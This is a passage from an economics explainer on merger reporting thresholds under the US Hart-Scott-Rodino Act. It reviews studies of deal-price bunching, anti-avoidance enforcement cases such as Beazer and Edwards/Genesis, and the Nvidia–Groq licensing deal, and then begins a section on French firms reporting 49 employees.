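The 324 extra mergers a year could fall anywhere in the newly exempt range, and a $20 million purchase counts as much as one at $49.9 million. Wollmann measured the kind of change shown in the exempt-band growth column of the earlier table of invented deal values.

Wollmann decided that the data were unsuitable for testing whether the number of deals jumps at $50 million, because buyers and sellers like round numbers. He found 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but 9 between $50.05 million and $50.15 million and 7 between $49.85 million and $49.95 million. The nearest comparable clusters were at $45 million, with 200 deals, and $55 million, with 142.

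The duty to report began above $50 million, so a deal at exactly that price was exempt. If a buyer and seller cut a price from $51 million to $50 million to avoid filing, their deal would be among the 293 and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding. Wollmann also doubted that companies would adjust prices to avoid filing, since the Act forbids it, but Kepler, Naiker and Stewart later found a spike in deals below the threshold among privately held targets.

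The exemption may also affect companies before anyone bids for them. Berger, De Angelis and Grullon (2023) report that some firms limited their size to attract a takeover bid that would escape review, by slowing asset growth and paying out more cash to shareholders. Unlike a price adjusted during negotiations, this changes the target company itself.

### Deals without a published price

The 2019 study could classify only deals with a known price. In 2023 Wollmann studied deals without one, using a sample of more than 123,000 mergers of US companies completed between 1994 and 2011. The database had no price for 59.7 percent of these mergers, usually because the companies had not disclosed the terms.

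After 2001, horizontal mergers without a published price also increased relative to other mergers, by 5 to 10 percentage points more than among newly exempt deals with a known price. If these deals had no published price only because they were too minor for anyone to announce in detail, the reform should have made no difference to them. By the end of the period, the number of deals without a published price had grown by nearly 50 percent relative to deals with one.

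Wollmann concludes that companies often withhold a merger's price to avoid attention. Publishing the terms brings no extra scrutiny if the agencies already have a notice of the merger, but a detailed announcement of an exempt merger may be how they learn of it. Many antitrust lawyers warn clients about this.

He inferred some of the missing prices from company accounts. Listed US companies must report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. The method works only for listed buyers and assumes that sellers with undisclosed prices were not paid in shares, so it covers only part of the sample. Most of the inferred prices were between $10 million and $100 million in 2022 dollars, so most of these deals would have been reportable under the original Act but were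 exempt after the reform.

Wollmann applied this spread of prices to all the undisclosed deals and estimated that exempt horizontal mergers completed after the reform affected $385 billion of output where the price was undisclosed and $273 billion where it was known, or $658 billion in all. The paper prints "million" after the second and third figures, but they must be billions for the sum to work. On these numbers, earlier estimates missed more than half of the affected output. The $385 billion figure is less certain than the $273 billion one because it assumes that private buyers paid prices similar to those paid by listed companies.

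Strategic silence about deal prices also makes bunching harder to measure. Three in five deals have no disclosed price, so an analyst cannot include them in a count by price. These deals are probably more common below the threshold than above it, in which case the observed counts would understate any excess just below the threshold.

### Did the additional mergers do harm?

Stapp accepts that the 2001 change increased merger activity but objects to the conclusion that competition suffered. He argues that industry codes are much broader than the markets in which companies compete. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code but do not compete for customers. In 52 of the 80 US cartel indictments in a study he cites, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. This is a good reason not to treat the $53 billion of affected output as lost competition.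 It is a weaker objection to the finding that companies responded to the reform, because broad codes alone would not make horizontal mergers diverge from other mergers in 2001.

Stapp also points out, and Wollmann concedes, that the data don't show which mergers were harmful and which were beneficial. Some of the extra deals may have been harmless mergers that companies had avoided because they feared a mistaken challenge or the cost of an investigation. The 2019 study therefore supports the claim that the reporting requirement deterred mergers, but not that the extra mergers were harmful.

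Stapp considers blocked mergers too rare to show whether enforcement changed. He is right, and their number is also a poor measure of deterrence. If companies drop their most doubtful deals before proposing them, the agencies will block few mergers even when the law is working well.

Later evidence on harm comes from *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024), which studied purchases of listed companies by other listed companies, where a public share price makes it hard to manipulate the value of a deal. The paper compared mergers up to $50 million below the threshold with mergers up to $50 million above it, and narrowed the range to $10 million in a stricter test. After exempt mergers, the buyers and their competitors spent less on research and equipment and obtained fewer patents than after reported ones.

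Competitors' share prices did better around the announcement of exempt mergers than around reported ones, and competitors' profits rose too. Both results fit a loss of competition, because a merger that only made the combined company more efficient should leave its competitors no better off. The effects were stronger for exempt mergers that a company made before its first reported merger than for those it made afterwards, which suggests that contact with the agencies restrains later behaviour.

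Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching below the threshold among these listed targets, and they infer that review did not deter companies from buying listed targets above it. This seems to conflict with Wollmann's account, in which lost deterrence explains the rise in mergers. Both could be right if review mainly deters purchases of private companies, or if it deters too small a share of listed-company purchases to leave a visible gap. Wollmann separately studied the response to dialysis mergers, in an industry where local markets are easier to identify.

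*The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) covers nearly five decades and links the 2001 change to more serial acquisitions and more deals within industries, particularly in services. It uses merger records, the agencies' annual reports and census data on businesses to measure how exposed each industry was to the reform, and compares more and less exposed industries over the following two decades. Recorded acquisitions in the more exposed industries also shifted towards larger deals.

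The shift towards larger deals is compatible with a reform that exempted small ones. A newly exempt $40 million purchase is large beside the $5 million purchases that companies could already make without notice, and Wollmann's work on undisclosed prices suggests that many small deals are missing from the records of deal values. Industry and labour-market changes after the reform also differed sharply between goods and services. These associations between industries are consistent with Wollmann's result on mergers within industries, but they don't show how much of the later change the reform caused.

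## Do merger prices bunch just below the US reporting threshold?

Between 2001 and 2020, US companies announced more mergers priced just below the reporting threshold than one would expect from the number at nearby prices. The excess probably totalled about 40 deals, most of them apparently purchases of private companies. Two other studies, one of publicly traded targets and one of dialysis clinics, found no bunching.

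### A spike that follows the threshold

Wollmann could not test for a spike at $50 million because buyers and sellers favor that round price anyway. The test became easier from 2005, when the threshold began to change each year, usually to a figure that wasn't round, such as $53.1 million in 2005 or $84.4 million in 2018. If a spike moves with the threshold, a preference for round prices is unlikely to explain it.

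In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart measured each deal's distance from the threshold in force at the time. For example, a $95 million deal in 2019, when the threshold was $90 million, counts as $5 million above it. They began with 34,839 deals worth more than $1 million, then removed those with incomplete records, those in industries with their own merger rules, such as banks and utilities, and purchases of hotels and rental property, which are always exempt. That left 19,886 deals announced between February 2001 and February 2020. The target was a private company in 77 percent of them.

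McCrary's density test showed a drop in density at the threshold, with a log difference of −0.680, about five times its standard error. Deals were therefore roughly half as common just above the threshold as just below it (e^−0.680 ≈ 0.51).

### The size of the excess

To count the extra deals, the three economists sorted prices into bins $2.5 million wide. They took the expected number of deals in each bin to be the average of the two bins next to it, which gave 121 just below the threshold and 141 just above. The actual numbers were 176 and 96, so the bin just below the threshold had 55 more deals than expected, an excess of 45 percent.

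This method overstates the excess because it compares the bin just below the threshold with an average that includes the bin just above, which bunching has depleted. The published figures are enough to calculate the counts in the two outer bins. The bin just above the threshold held 96 deals, and its average with the outer bin below the threshold is 121, so that outer bin held about 146. The bin just below the threshold held 176 deals, and its average with the outer bin above the threshold is 141, so that outer bin held about 106. A straight line from 146 to 106 gives expected counts that neither central bin affects. The last column of the table shows this recalculation, which does not appear in the paper.

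| Distance from threshold | Deals | Expected, average of neighbours | Expected, straight line (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5–5 million below | about 146 | | 146 |
| Up to $2.5 million below | 176 | 121 | 133 |
| Up to $2.5 million above | 96 | 141 | 119 |
| $2.5–5 million above | about 106 | | 106 |
| Excess just below | | 55 (45%) | 43 (33%) |
| Shortfall just above | | 45 (32%) | 23 (20%) |

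Kepler, Naiker and Stewart estimate that there are 28 to 45 percent more deals just below the threshold than expected. The lower figure comes from extending the growth rate of the six bins further down, which predicts 138 deals just below the threshold, 38 fewer than the actual number. The recalculated 33 percent is closer to the low end of the range than the "approximately 40%" in the paper's abstract is.

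Even 33 percent may be slightly too high. In a chart that measures distance from the threshold in percentages, deals are scarcer than expected up to 4 percent above it ($3.6 million in 2019). Some of the missing deals therefore belong in the outer bin, and adding them would raise the straight line and shrink the excess. If the counts are independent, the excess of 43 is about three times its standard error, but the shortfall of 23 is less than twice its own, so the evidence for the excess is stronger.

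The excess of 43 deals over 19 years is a little over two a year. Wollmann estimated that growth across the newly exempt band added 324 horizontal mergers a year. His sample has about three times as many deals a year, but tripling the bunching figure to adjust for this gives only about seven.

The paper also estimates that scrutiny of the excess deals would have added 4 to 6 percent to the number of second requests, the agencies' demands for more documents. That assumes every excess deal would have drawn a second request, whereas only about 3 percent of notified deals did. Deals that companies arrange to avoid notification are probably riskier than average, but surely not all of them would have led to an investigation.

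### Placebo thresholds and round prices

As a check, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart repeated the density test at 50 false thresholds, from 1 to 25 percent above or below the real one. The real threshold gave the second-strongest result. The false threshold 1 percent above it gave a slightly stronger one, but it is less than $1 million away and picks up much of the same spike. When they used 100 false thresholds, the real one ranked first. From these ranks, they estimate the probability of getting so strong a result by chance at about 4 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Both estimates are rough because neighbouring false thresholds use nearly the same deals.

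Another check uses deals that would be exempt at any price near the threshold. Hotel and rental property deals showed no jump, but only eight were within 10 percent of the threshold, so a jump would have been hard to detect. The company-size test, which exempts some deals above the threshold because one of the companies is too small, provides a better comparison. Of the 545 deals near the threshold with enough information to apply this test, 68 were exempt under it, about 25 below the threshold and 43 above. Of the other 477, about 288 were below and 189 above. Prices bunch below the threshold only among deals for which a lower price would have removed the duty to file.

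Round prices could still contribute. The threshold was $50 million until early 2005, $70.9 million in 2013 and $90 million in 2019, so deals at $50 million, $70 million and $90 million in those years fell at or just below it. To test this, the economists assigned each year the following year's threshold. The set of dollar figures is almost the same, so a preference for round prices should produce the spike again, but they found no jump.

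This check has two weaknesses. For deals in 2001 to 2003, the following year's threshold was also $50 million, so it isn't really a placebo. In later years, prices just below the next threshold are often just above the current one, where deals are scarce, and this could hide a small spike at a round number. But round prices should also have produced a pile-up among the 68 deals that were exempt because of company size, and there was none. Round prices may account for some of the 43 extra deals, though probably not most.

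Companies could also have waited for the threshold to rise. A $51 million deal was reportable at the end of 2004 but exempt after the increase in March 2005. Of 55 deals priced between an old threshold and a new one and announced within three months of the change, 26 came before the increase and 29 after. If companies had commonly waited, far more would have come after.

### What a seller gets for accepting less

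A lower price costs the seller money, so the buyer has to offer something else. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart compared the contracts of 366 deals priced up to 10 percent below the threshold with those of 274 deals up to 10 percent above it.

| Term of the deal | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an earnout | 16% | 11% |
| Payment in cash, or cash and other non-share forms | 85% | 76% |
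| Payment entirely in shares | 4% | 9% |
| Target's chief executive keeps a job or a stake | 80% | 68% |

An earnout is a later payment that depends on how the acquired company performs. Because the eventual price is unknown, the buyer's board must estimate the deal's fair value in good faith, which leaves room for judgement. Suppose the threshold is $60 million, and a buyer pays $50 million at once and promises another $20 million if a product wins approval. Ignoring interest, the deal is worth $59 million if the board puts the chance of approval at 45 percent, and $61 million at 55 percent. In published correspondence with the FTC, buyers have asked through their lawyers whether they may choose these probabilities themselves.

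Among deals somewhat further below the threshold, 11 percent had earnouts, the same share as just above it. Earnouts were therefore more common only in the range just below the threshold, where they would help avoid a filing. At 11 percent, that range would contain about 40 deals with earnouts instead of the 58 observed.

A seller may also accept a lower price if the buyer pays in cash. A seller paid in the buyer's shares generally has to hold them for at least six months under US securities rules and bears the risk that they lose value. The buyer may also make up for a lower price by paying for insurance against lawsuits for the target's former directors, or by accepting a larger deductible before it can claim compensation from the seller for undisclosed problems.

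Moving a typical deal from just above the threshold to just below it meant cutting the price by about $1.5 million in 2001 and $2.7 million in 2019. The paper estimates the average cost of the insurance at $1.24 million, the net value to the seller of a larger deductible at $0.14 million, and the value of two or three years' employment for the chief executive at $0.6–0.9 million. Together these come to about $2.0–2.3 million. However, the chief executive benefits from the job, while the target's other shareholders bear their share of the price cut.

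These differences support the idea that buyers and sellers adjust terms to get below the threshold, but the evidence is stronger for some terms than others. The gap in chief executives' jobs and stakes is unlikely to be due to chance, while the earnout gap is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence on insurance is weak. In one comparison of 142 private targets, 38 percent had extended cover below the threshold against 27 percent above, but the paper's summary figures for a larger group show 54 percent below and 51 percent above. The paper's regressions support manipulation more consistently, but they control for the deal's value, which together with the year determines whether a deal is below the threshold. That makes the estimates hard to interpret, so the simple shares are probably a safer guide.

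If buyers do use these terms to lower a recorded price, this is mostly a reporting response, because the same company changes hands and the buyer may pay about the same in total.

### Who gains from staying below

During the study period, companies submitted 31,056 merger notifications and the agencies issued 928 second requests, a rate of about 3 percent. Lawyers told Kepler, Naiker and Stewart that complying with a second request costs $5–10 million and takes six months on average. The expected cost for an ordinary deal is therefore $150,000–300,000, which hardly justifies changing the price by $2 million. If the companies think they have a 50 percent chance of a second request, the expected cost rises to $2.5–5 million, and they also risk losing the deal, since 77 percent of second requests led to a challenge.

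Competitors that want to merge should therefore bunch more than other companies. The density test found a jump when the economists restricted it to horizontal mergers, and their regressions suggest that bunching is strongest when both companies are in the same state. The simple shares are less clear, since horizontal mergers make up 28 percent of deals just below the threshold and 26 percent just above. The difference is larger, 43 percent against 35 percent, on a second measure based on how many of the target's lines of business the buyer shares.

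A merger that stays below the threshold isn't necessarily harmful, because companies with harmless deals also want to avoid a costly investigation. So the economists looked at what happened after the deals. In the year after horizontal deals just below the threshold, average gross margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after those just above it.

The paper could examine retail prices for only three mergers. After one just below the threshold, in beauty products, competitors raised the prices of products that overlapped with the target's by 5.5 percent relative to their other products. The other two mergers, one just above the threshold and one well below it, had no such effect. The paper's estimate that bunched deals cost consumers $182–454 million over ten years assumes that 55 deals all resembled the beauty merger, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

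### Publicly traded targets

Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied purchases of one listed company by another between 2001 and 2019. They found 104 deals within $10 million below the threshold and 97 within $10 million above it. The density test showed no significant jump at the threshold, either for all these deals or for horizontal mergers alone. They also found no jump among withdrawn deals. When they plotted deals for private targets, they saw substantially more below the threshold than above, as Kepler, Naiker and Stewart had.

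Their explanation is that listed companies have less freedom to accept a lower price in exchange for other benefits. Shareholders vote on the sale and can compare the offer with the share price, and boards tend to be more independent of a chief executive who might want a job with the buyer. Premiums over the share price support this account. If buyers were pushing prices down to avoid a filing, premiums should be lower just below the threshold, but they were about 8.5 percentage points higher.

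The figures in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* point in the same direction. Its shares of public targets imply about 69 deals for public targets up to 10 percent below the threshold and 63 up to 10 percent above, a ratio of 1.1. For private targets, the implied counts are about 297 and 211, a ratio of 1.4.

Neither comparison is precise, though, and the density test is weak with only about 100 deals on each side. Counts of 104 and 97 are compatible with a true ratio between about 0.8 and 1.4, so the data rule out a large pile-up among public targets but not a moderate one.

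### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann's other null result is more surprising because the companies had so much to gain. Patients use nearby clinics, so a purchase of about $4 million can remove a clinic's only competitor. In most years from 1996 to 2017, a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen or more clinics without notifying anyone.

In Wollmann's 2021 working paper, the FTC's response to a merger it had notice of depends on how much the merger raises a standard measure of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares. A merger raises this measure by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If three clinics each have a third of the patients and two of them merge, it rises by 2 × 33.3 × 33.3, or about 2,200 points. The FTC required the sale of a clinic in about three quarters of the mergers it had notice of that raised the measure by around 2,000 points, and in a larger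 share of those that raised it more. It almost never required a sale when a merger was exempt from reporting, even if one company ended up with every clinic in the market.

Wollmann, summarizing the version forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy* for Microeconomic Insights, estimates that exemption reduces the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent, all else equal. Medicare, the US public health insurer, largely sets the price of dialysis, so clinics compete on quality. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 percent. He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger in the period would have brought benefits worth $2.1 billion for about $10 million in agency costs, excluding the companies' filing costs.

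Despite these incentives, Wollmann saw no bunching of deal values at the threshold. In a footnote, he assumes that companies do not manipulate values because the fines can exceed $42,000 a day, and notes that the lack of bunching is consistent with this. He does not test whether the fines deter anyone. The same fines applied to the companies in Kepler, Naiker and Stewart's sample, some of which apparently did adjust their prices, so the fines alone cannot explain why dialysis deals did not bunch.

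He also predicted a merger's value largely from the number of clinics in it. His search for bunching can therefore detect companies that buy fewer clinics to stay below the threshold, but it misses those that negotiate a lower price. With a $75 million threshold and clinics at $4 million each, buying 18 clinics instead of 19 lowers the predicted value from $76 million to $72 million. Negotiating the price of 19 clinics down to $74 million also makes the deal exempt, but its predicted value stays at $76 million.

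Wollmann's comparison with actual filings is more informative. If a buyer had cut its price to stay below the threshold, he would predict a filing and find none. He found filings for 98.97 percent of the clinic acquisitions he predicted were reportable. The remaining 1 percent is about 22 clinics, roughly the number in a single merger near the modern threshold. All of the discrepancies date from the earliest years, when public records of filings were less complete. Dialysis companies therefore seem to have rarely, if ever, cut prices to avoid reporting.

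Firms can also stay exempt by splitting a purchase into smaller pieces. Only about 10 percent of the proposed acquisitions were partial sales of a target, so this cannot have been common. However, in about 20 cases one large chain sold a single clinic to another, and these sales involved unusually large increases in local concentration. Wollmann considers them consistent with economist Fiona Scott Morton's suggestion that intentional avoidance is hard for the FTC to spot and profitable when it succeeds.

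### Deals with no published price

All of these tests leave out the many deals with no published price, which are probably more common below the threshold than above it. To illustrate the effect with invented rates, suppose companies publish the price in 40 percent of deals below the threshold and 50 percent of deals above it. The four bins would then represent about 365, 440, 192 and 212 deals. A straight line between the outer two predicts about 314 deals just below the threshold, so the excess would be 126 deals, or 40 percent, instead of the 43 deals, or 33 percent, estimated from published prices. The percentage rises only moderately because adding the missing deals to the outer bins also raises the prediction. The number of extra deals almost triples, mainly because the published counts leave out more than half of all deals.

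Earnouts can also make a legally exempt deal appear above the threshold, if a database records the full amount of the earnout while the buyer's board counts only its expected value. Like other errors in recorded size, this would spread out the spike just below the threshold and partly fill the hole just above it.

### When bunching is possible

The results for private and public targets are compatible. Companies can adjust the price of a private target more easily than that of a public one, because outsiders have no market value to compare it with and the owner or chief executive can more easily accept compensation in another form.

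The dialysis result fits less well, since the chains had strong reasons to avoid review and many of the clinics they bought had independent owners. One possible reason is that clinics sell at fairly standard prices, so an unusually low price would look suspicious to an agency that repeatedly reviews the same few buyers. Another is that few companies needed to adjust a price, because a chain of a dozen clinics could sell at its full value and still be exempt.

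An industry can also have too few deals for a pile-up to be visible. In healthcare, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart counted 13 deals within 10 percent below the threshold and 16 within 10 percent above it over 19 years. For electronic equipment, the figures were 22 and 11. These counts are too small to reveal much about either industry, but they show how a spike across the economy can be absent from one part of it. In dialysis, more than 2,000 clinics were acquired without any notice to the government, nearly all of them in deals that did not need to be sized just below the threshold to avoid reporting.

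## How does the law treat deals built to stay below the threshold?

A company may lawfully avoid an HSR filing by buying less or paying less, but not by making a larger purchase look like a smaller one. To tell the difference, the antitrust agencies need to know why the companies chose the arrangement and what the seller actually received, and they can't learn either from a list of deal prices.

### Purpose and substance

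Section 801.90 of the HSR Act regulations, the anti-avoidance rule, covers any transaction or other device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010). The agencies disregard the device and decide whether a filing is required by looking at the substance of the transaction.

The government has to show that the companies chose the arrangement to avoid filing and that the deal was in substance large enough to report. The deal's size in substance includes everything the buyer pays for the voting shares, in whatever form, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed against Edwards and Genesis.

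Suppose the threshold is $119.5 million, and a buyer and seller cut their price from $121 million to $119 million to avoid waiting for a review. They don't have to report the deal, because the buyer pays only $119 million. The law firm HSF Kramer considers such a deal lawful even if the companies set the price expressly to avoid a filing. But if the buyer also pays the seller $2 million for the same shares under another contract, the deal is worth $121 million in substance and they must report it.

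On this reading, Wollmann was too strict when he assumed that the Act forbids companies to adjust their prices. Some of the deals that Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found just below the threshold may be lawful, because the seller accepted a lower price. The legality of others depends on how a court would classify what the seller received instead. A salary for a chief executive who keeps working is hardly a payment for the target's shares, but insurance that the buyer provides for the target's former directors is harder to classify.

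### Adding earlier purchases to the new one

A separate rule covers a buyer who acquires a company in portions. Under section 801.13, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, the value that counts is

value of voting shares already held + value of voting shares now being bought

At the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million, a buyer that already owns $90 million of a company's voting shares and wants another $50 million must file before the second purchase, unless an exemption applies. Neither purchase is large enough by itself to require filing, but together they total $140 million. The buyer must add the purchases together whether or not it split them to avoid filing.

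Voting shares and assets always count together if the buyer gets them from the same company in the same transaction, according to an FTC overview. But in an example from the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, a purchase of assets and a later purchase of voting shares don't count as one transaction, so the second purchase is exempt if the shares alone are worth less than the threshold. Non-voting shares are normally left out of the total, as Cooley explains, and this omission became central to the Edwards case.

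### Beazer and Koppers, 1987

In the 1980s the HSR threshold was only $15 million. A bidder buying shares in a large listed company could reach it long before owning more than 5 percent, the point at which US securities rules require disclosure. The bidder also had to tell the target about its HSR filing, which revealed its plan. HSF Kramer describes investors who had an investment bank buy shares for them, under an agreement that let the bank later sell the shares to the investor or the investor demand them. The government brought three cases over such arrangements in 1988. All of them settled, including one in which Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000.

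Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership to pursue Koppers, a US producer of construction materials and chemicals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements*, Beazer had a plan by late September 1987 to acquire all of Koppers. By 16 October a Beazer subsidiary had bought about $14 million of Koppers shares. On that day it formed a partnership with subsidiaries of Shearson Lehman, a Wall Street firm, and NatWest, a British bank. Beazer held 49 percent, Shearson 46.1 percent and NatWest 4.9 percent.

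On 19 October the partnership bought about $8 million of Koppers shares, bringing the combined holding to roughly $22 million, and nobody filed. No partner owned half of the partnership, so under the rules it had no parent company whose shares would be added to its own. It was also a new entity without a regular balance sheet, which put it below the Act's size threshold for the companies involved.

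Beazer's subsidiary kept buying separately, and by 27 October its own holding was worth $14.8 million. It had a third more shares than on 16 October, but their value had risen by only $0.8 million because the value per share had fallen from about $41 to $32 during the stock market crash. The fall let Beazer buy more while staying under $15 million.

HSF Kramer notes that a buyer planning to cross the threshold may stop just short of it, file, wait and then continue. The $14.8 million holding was therefore not in itself the violation. The government objected to the partnership, which Beazer controlled completely. Under an attached agreement, Beazer could later buy out its two partners, and they could require it to, for the amount they had put in plus 25 percent a year. Because that price did not depend on what Koppers was worth, Shearson and NatWest were closer to lenders than to owners.

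HSF Kramer contrasts this with a company in which two buyers hold 49 percent each and an unrelated investor holds 2 percent. Even if the buyers chose this split to avoid a filing, the law firm thinks the rule does not apply as long as they have no plan to take over the 2 percent later.

When Beazer filed on 3 March 1988, the combined holding was about $63 million, more than four times the threshold. The maximum penalty was $10,000 a day for 152 days, or $1.52 million, and in 1992 Beazer agreed to pay half of that without admitting a violation. According to the FTC's *Beazer PLC Agrees to Pay $760,000 Civil Penalty* (1992), the commissioners accepted the settlement by four votes to one. The dissenter, Mary Azcuenaga, saw no reason to believe that Beazer had violated the rule.

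### When a business reason is no defence

The first civil penalty case under the rule this century concerned a delayed filing rather than a price near the threshold. Toshiba needed to record the sale of its medical subsidiary to Canon before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, too soon for an HSR review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options on the voting shares, while a shell company held voting control. Canon exercised the options that December, after the agencies had cleared the deal. In 2019 the two companies each paid $2.5 million to settle the case.

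FTC staff later rejected the argument that a legitimate business reason is enough. They ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish for quick money was legitimate, but it got the money quickly only because the filing was delayed. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax advantage is not an avoidance device, even if it also removes the need to file.

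HSF Kramer objects that the staff cannot decide every case by asking one question. A buyer and seller who cut their price to $119 million also benefit from not filing, but have done nothing unlawful. The question is a reasonable test of purpose, but the government still has to show that the deal was reportable in substance.

### Edwards and Genesis, 2024 to 2026

In the Edwards case, the price was close to the threshold, and the government had documents in which the companies discussed it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Edwards began negotiating to buy JC Medical early in 2024 and wanted a price below $119.5 million, the threshold at the time, to avoid the delay of a review. Edwards was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only rival in US trials, without telling JC Medical or Genesis.

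Genesis valued JC Medical at $125–150 million and refused any offer below the threshold. In April 2024 JC Medical proposed that Edwards pay $115 million plus milestone payments and also invest $10–35 million in Genesis. It sent Edwards a separate term sheet for each part, in an email that made clear both belonged to the same transaction. Edwards completed the purchase on 22 July. On 9 August it paid $25 million for non-voting shares in Genesis. Under the ordinary rules, those shares did not count towards the threshold.

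The government needed to count only about $2.7 million of the $25 million investment, or 11 percent, as part of the price to reach the threshold. The milestone payments had an ostensible value of about $1.8 million, so the declared price was about $116.8 million. The complaint alleges only that "a sufficient part" of the investment was payment for JC Medical. This is easier to prove than a claim that all of it was, since Edwards did receive shares in Genesis for its money.

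The evidence of intent to avoid review was unusually direct. Edwards told JenaValve that the JC Medical purchase had no HSR review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional". According to MLex's *US FTC contends Edwards sped prior merger as it negotiated JenaValve deal*, an internal text message described JC Medical and Genesis as "all aligned in avoiding" the notification process.

The alleged violation came to light during the in-depth investigation of the JenaValve deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*. The FTC sued to stop that purchase, and Edwards abandoned it after a court granted a preliminary injunction in January 2026. The companies had not publicly announced the JC Medical purchase when they closed it, and the agencies might never have read Edwards' emails if it had not later bid for JenaValve.

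On 13 July 2026 the FTC announced that Edwards would pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. The maximum penalty was $53,088 a day for each company over 721 days, or about $77 million in total. Cooley calculates that the companies agreed to pay about 16 percent of the maximum, compared with half in Beazer's case. The government reduced the penalty partly because the companies were willing to settle, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

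For five years, Edwards must also notify the FTC before buying any stake in a company that sells this type of valve in the United States or has it in US trials, even if the deal is far below the HSR threshold. The settlement needs a judge's approval after a period for public comment. No court has tried the allegations, and both companies deny wrongdoing. Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law.

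### From a spike to a penalty

A density test needs only a list of prices and dates, but it shows that companies arranged some deals to fall below the threshold without showing which ones. It therefore cannot replace the kind of evidence used in the case against Edwards, which required term sheets, emails and testimony about one deal. Most deals just below the threshold would probably have been there anyway, and in some of the others the seller may lawfully have taken a lower price.

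This helps explain why a visible spike has led to so few penalties. Between 2001 and 2020, the period in which Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found the spike, the agencies settled only one civil penalty case under section 801.90. It was against Canon and Toshiba, and that deal's price was far from the threshold. The law also doesn't let competitors or customers bring a private antitrust action over a missed HSR filing.

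A spike in deals just below the threshold is more useful for choosing which deals to investigate than for proving that any one of them was built to avoid reporting. An agency could, for example, examine deals within 2 or 3 percent of the threshold in which the buyer also signed a second contract with the seller. An authority applying an anti-avoidance rule to AI training runs would likewise need evidence about the particular run.

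### Nvidia and Groq

Companies can also avoid filing, at almost any price, by changing the form of a deal. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay Groq, a smaller chip company, a reported $20 billion, more than 150 times the HSR threshold, but the companies did not file. Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees, including its chief executive. HSF Kramer explains that the FTC office that handles HSR filings has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the rules, and hiring people does not require a filing either.

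In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive on 19 March 2026, the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They argued that a licence open to other companies is worth much less to those companies once Groq's engineers work for Nvidia. They quoted section 801.90 and asked whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia answered, in a statement quoted in the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*, that it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business."

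HSF Kramer agrees with Nvidia about the anti-avoidance rule, though not necessarily about whether the deal harms competition. Nobody held shares on Nvidia's behalf, as Beazer's partners did for Beazer, and Groq kept operating and could still license its technology to others. The firm accepts that the answer could change if a licence were non-exclusive only in name, for example because the licensor dissolved after granting it. The senators are more persuasive about what Nvidia gained than about the wording of the rule, since the rule applies the Act to a transaction's substance and the Act does not cover hiring.

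The Justice Department has opened an investigation into whether Nvidia tried to avoid review, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* in September 2026. They said the investigation could end in a fine or in no finding of wrongdoing.

License-and-hire deals would not add to a spike below the threshold, however common they became, because nobody records them as mergers worth slightly less than the limit. Cooley reports that the FTC has asked for public comment on whether to extend the filing requirement to these deals. If the FTC extended it, the agencies would no longer have to prove why a company chose to license and hire instead of buying.

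## Why do so many French firms report 49 employees?

Many of the French firms that report 49 employees have more. On their 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, but the spike at 49 disappears when the same firms' staff are counted from payroll records. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) compared the two sources in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* for France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister. Researchers can rarely make such a check for US mergers, because the published price is usually the only figure for a deal's size.

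### Duties that start at 50 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, list the main duties of a French firm with 50 or more employees in the years they studied, 1995 to 2007. The firm had to:

- set up a works council, a body of staff representatives, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions
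- appoint a union representative if its workers wanted one
- establish a profit-sharing plan
- report all its labour contracts to the administration in detail every month
- carry out a formal professional assessment of each worker older than 45
- accept higher liability for workplace accidents, and higher costs if it dismissed ten or more people together.

Only the works council's budget has an obvious cost, roughly €4,800 a year for a firm with 50 people on the average wage of about €31,900. The other duties mostly take up managers' time, which is hard to value. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that some managers may dislike sharing control with employees. A firm that reaches 50 employees also loses some small-business benefits, such as a year's exemption from social security contributions on new hires in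 certain rural areas.

### Estimating the cost from firm sizes

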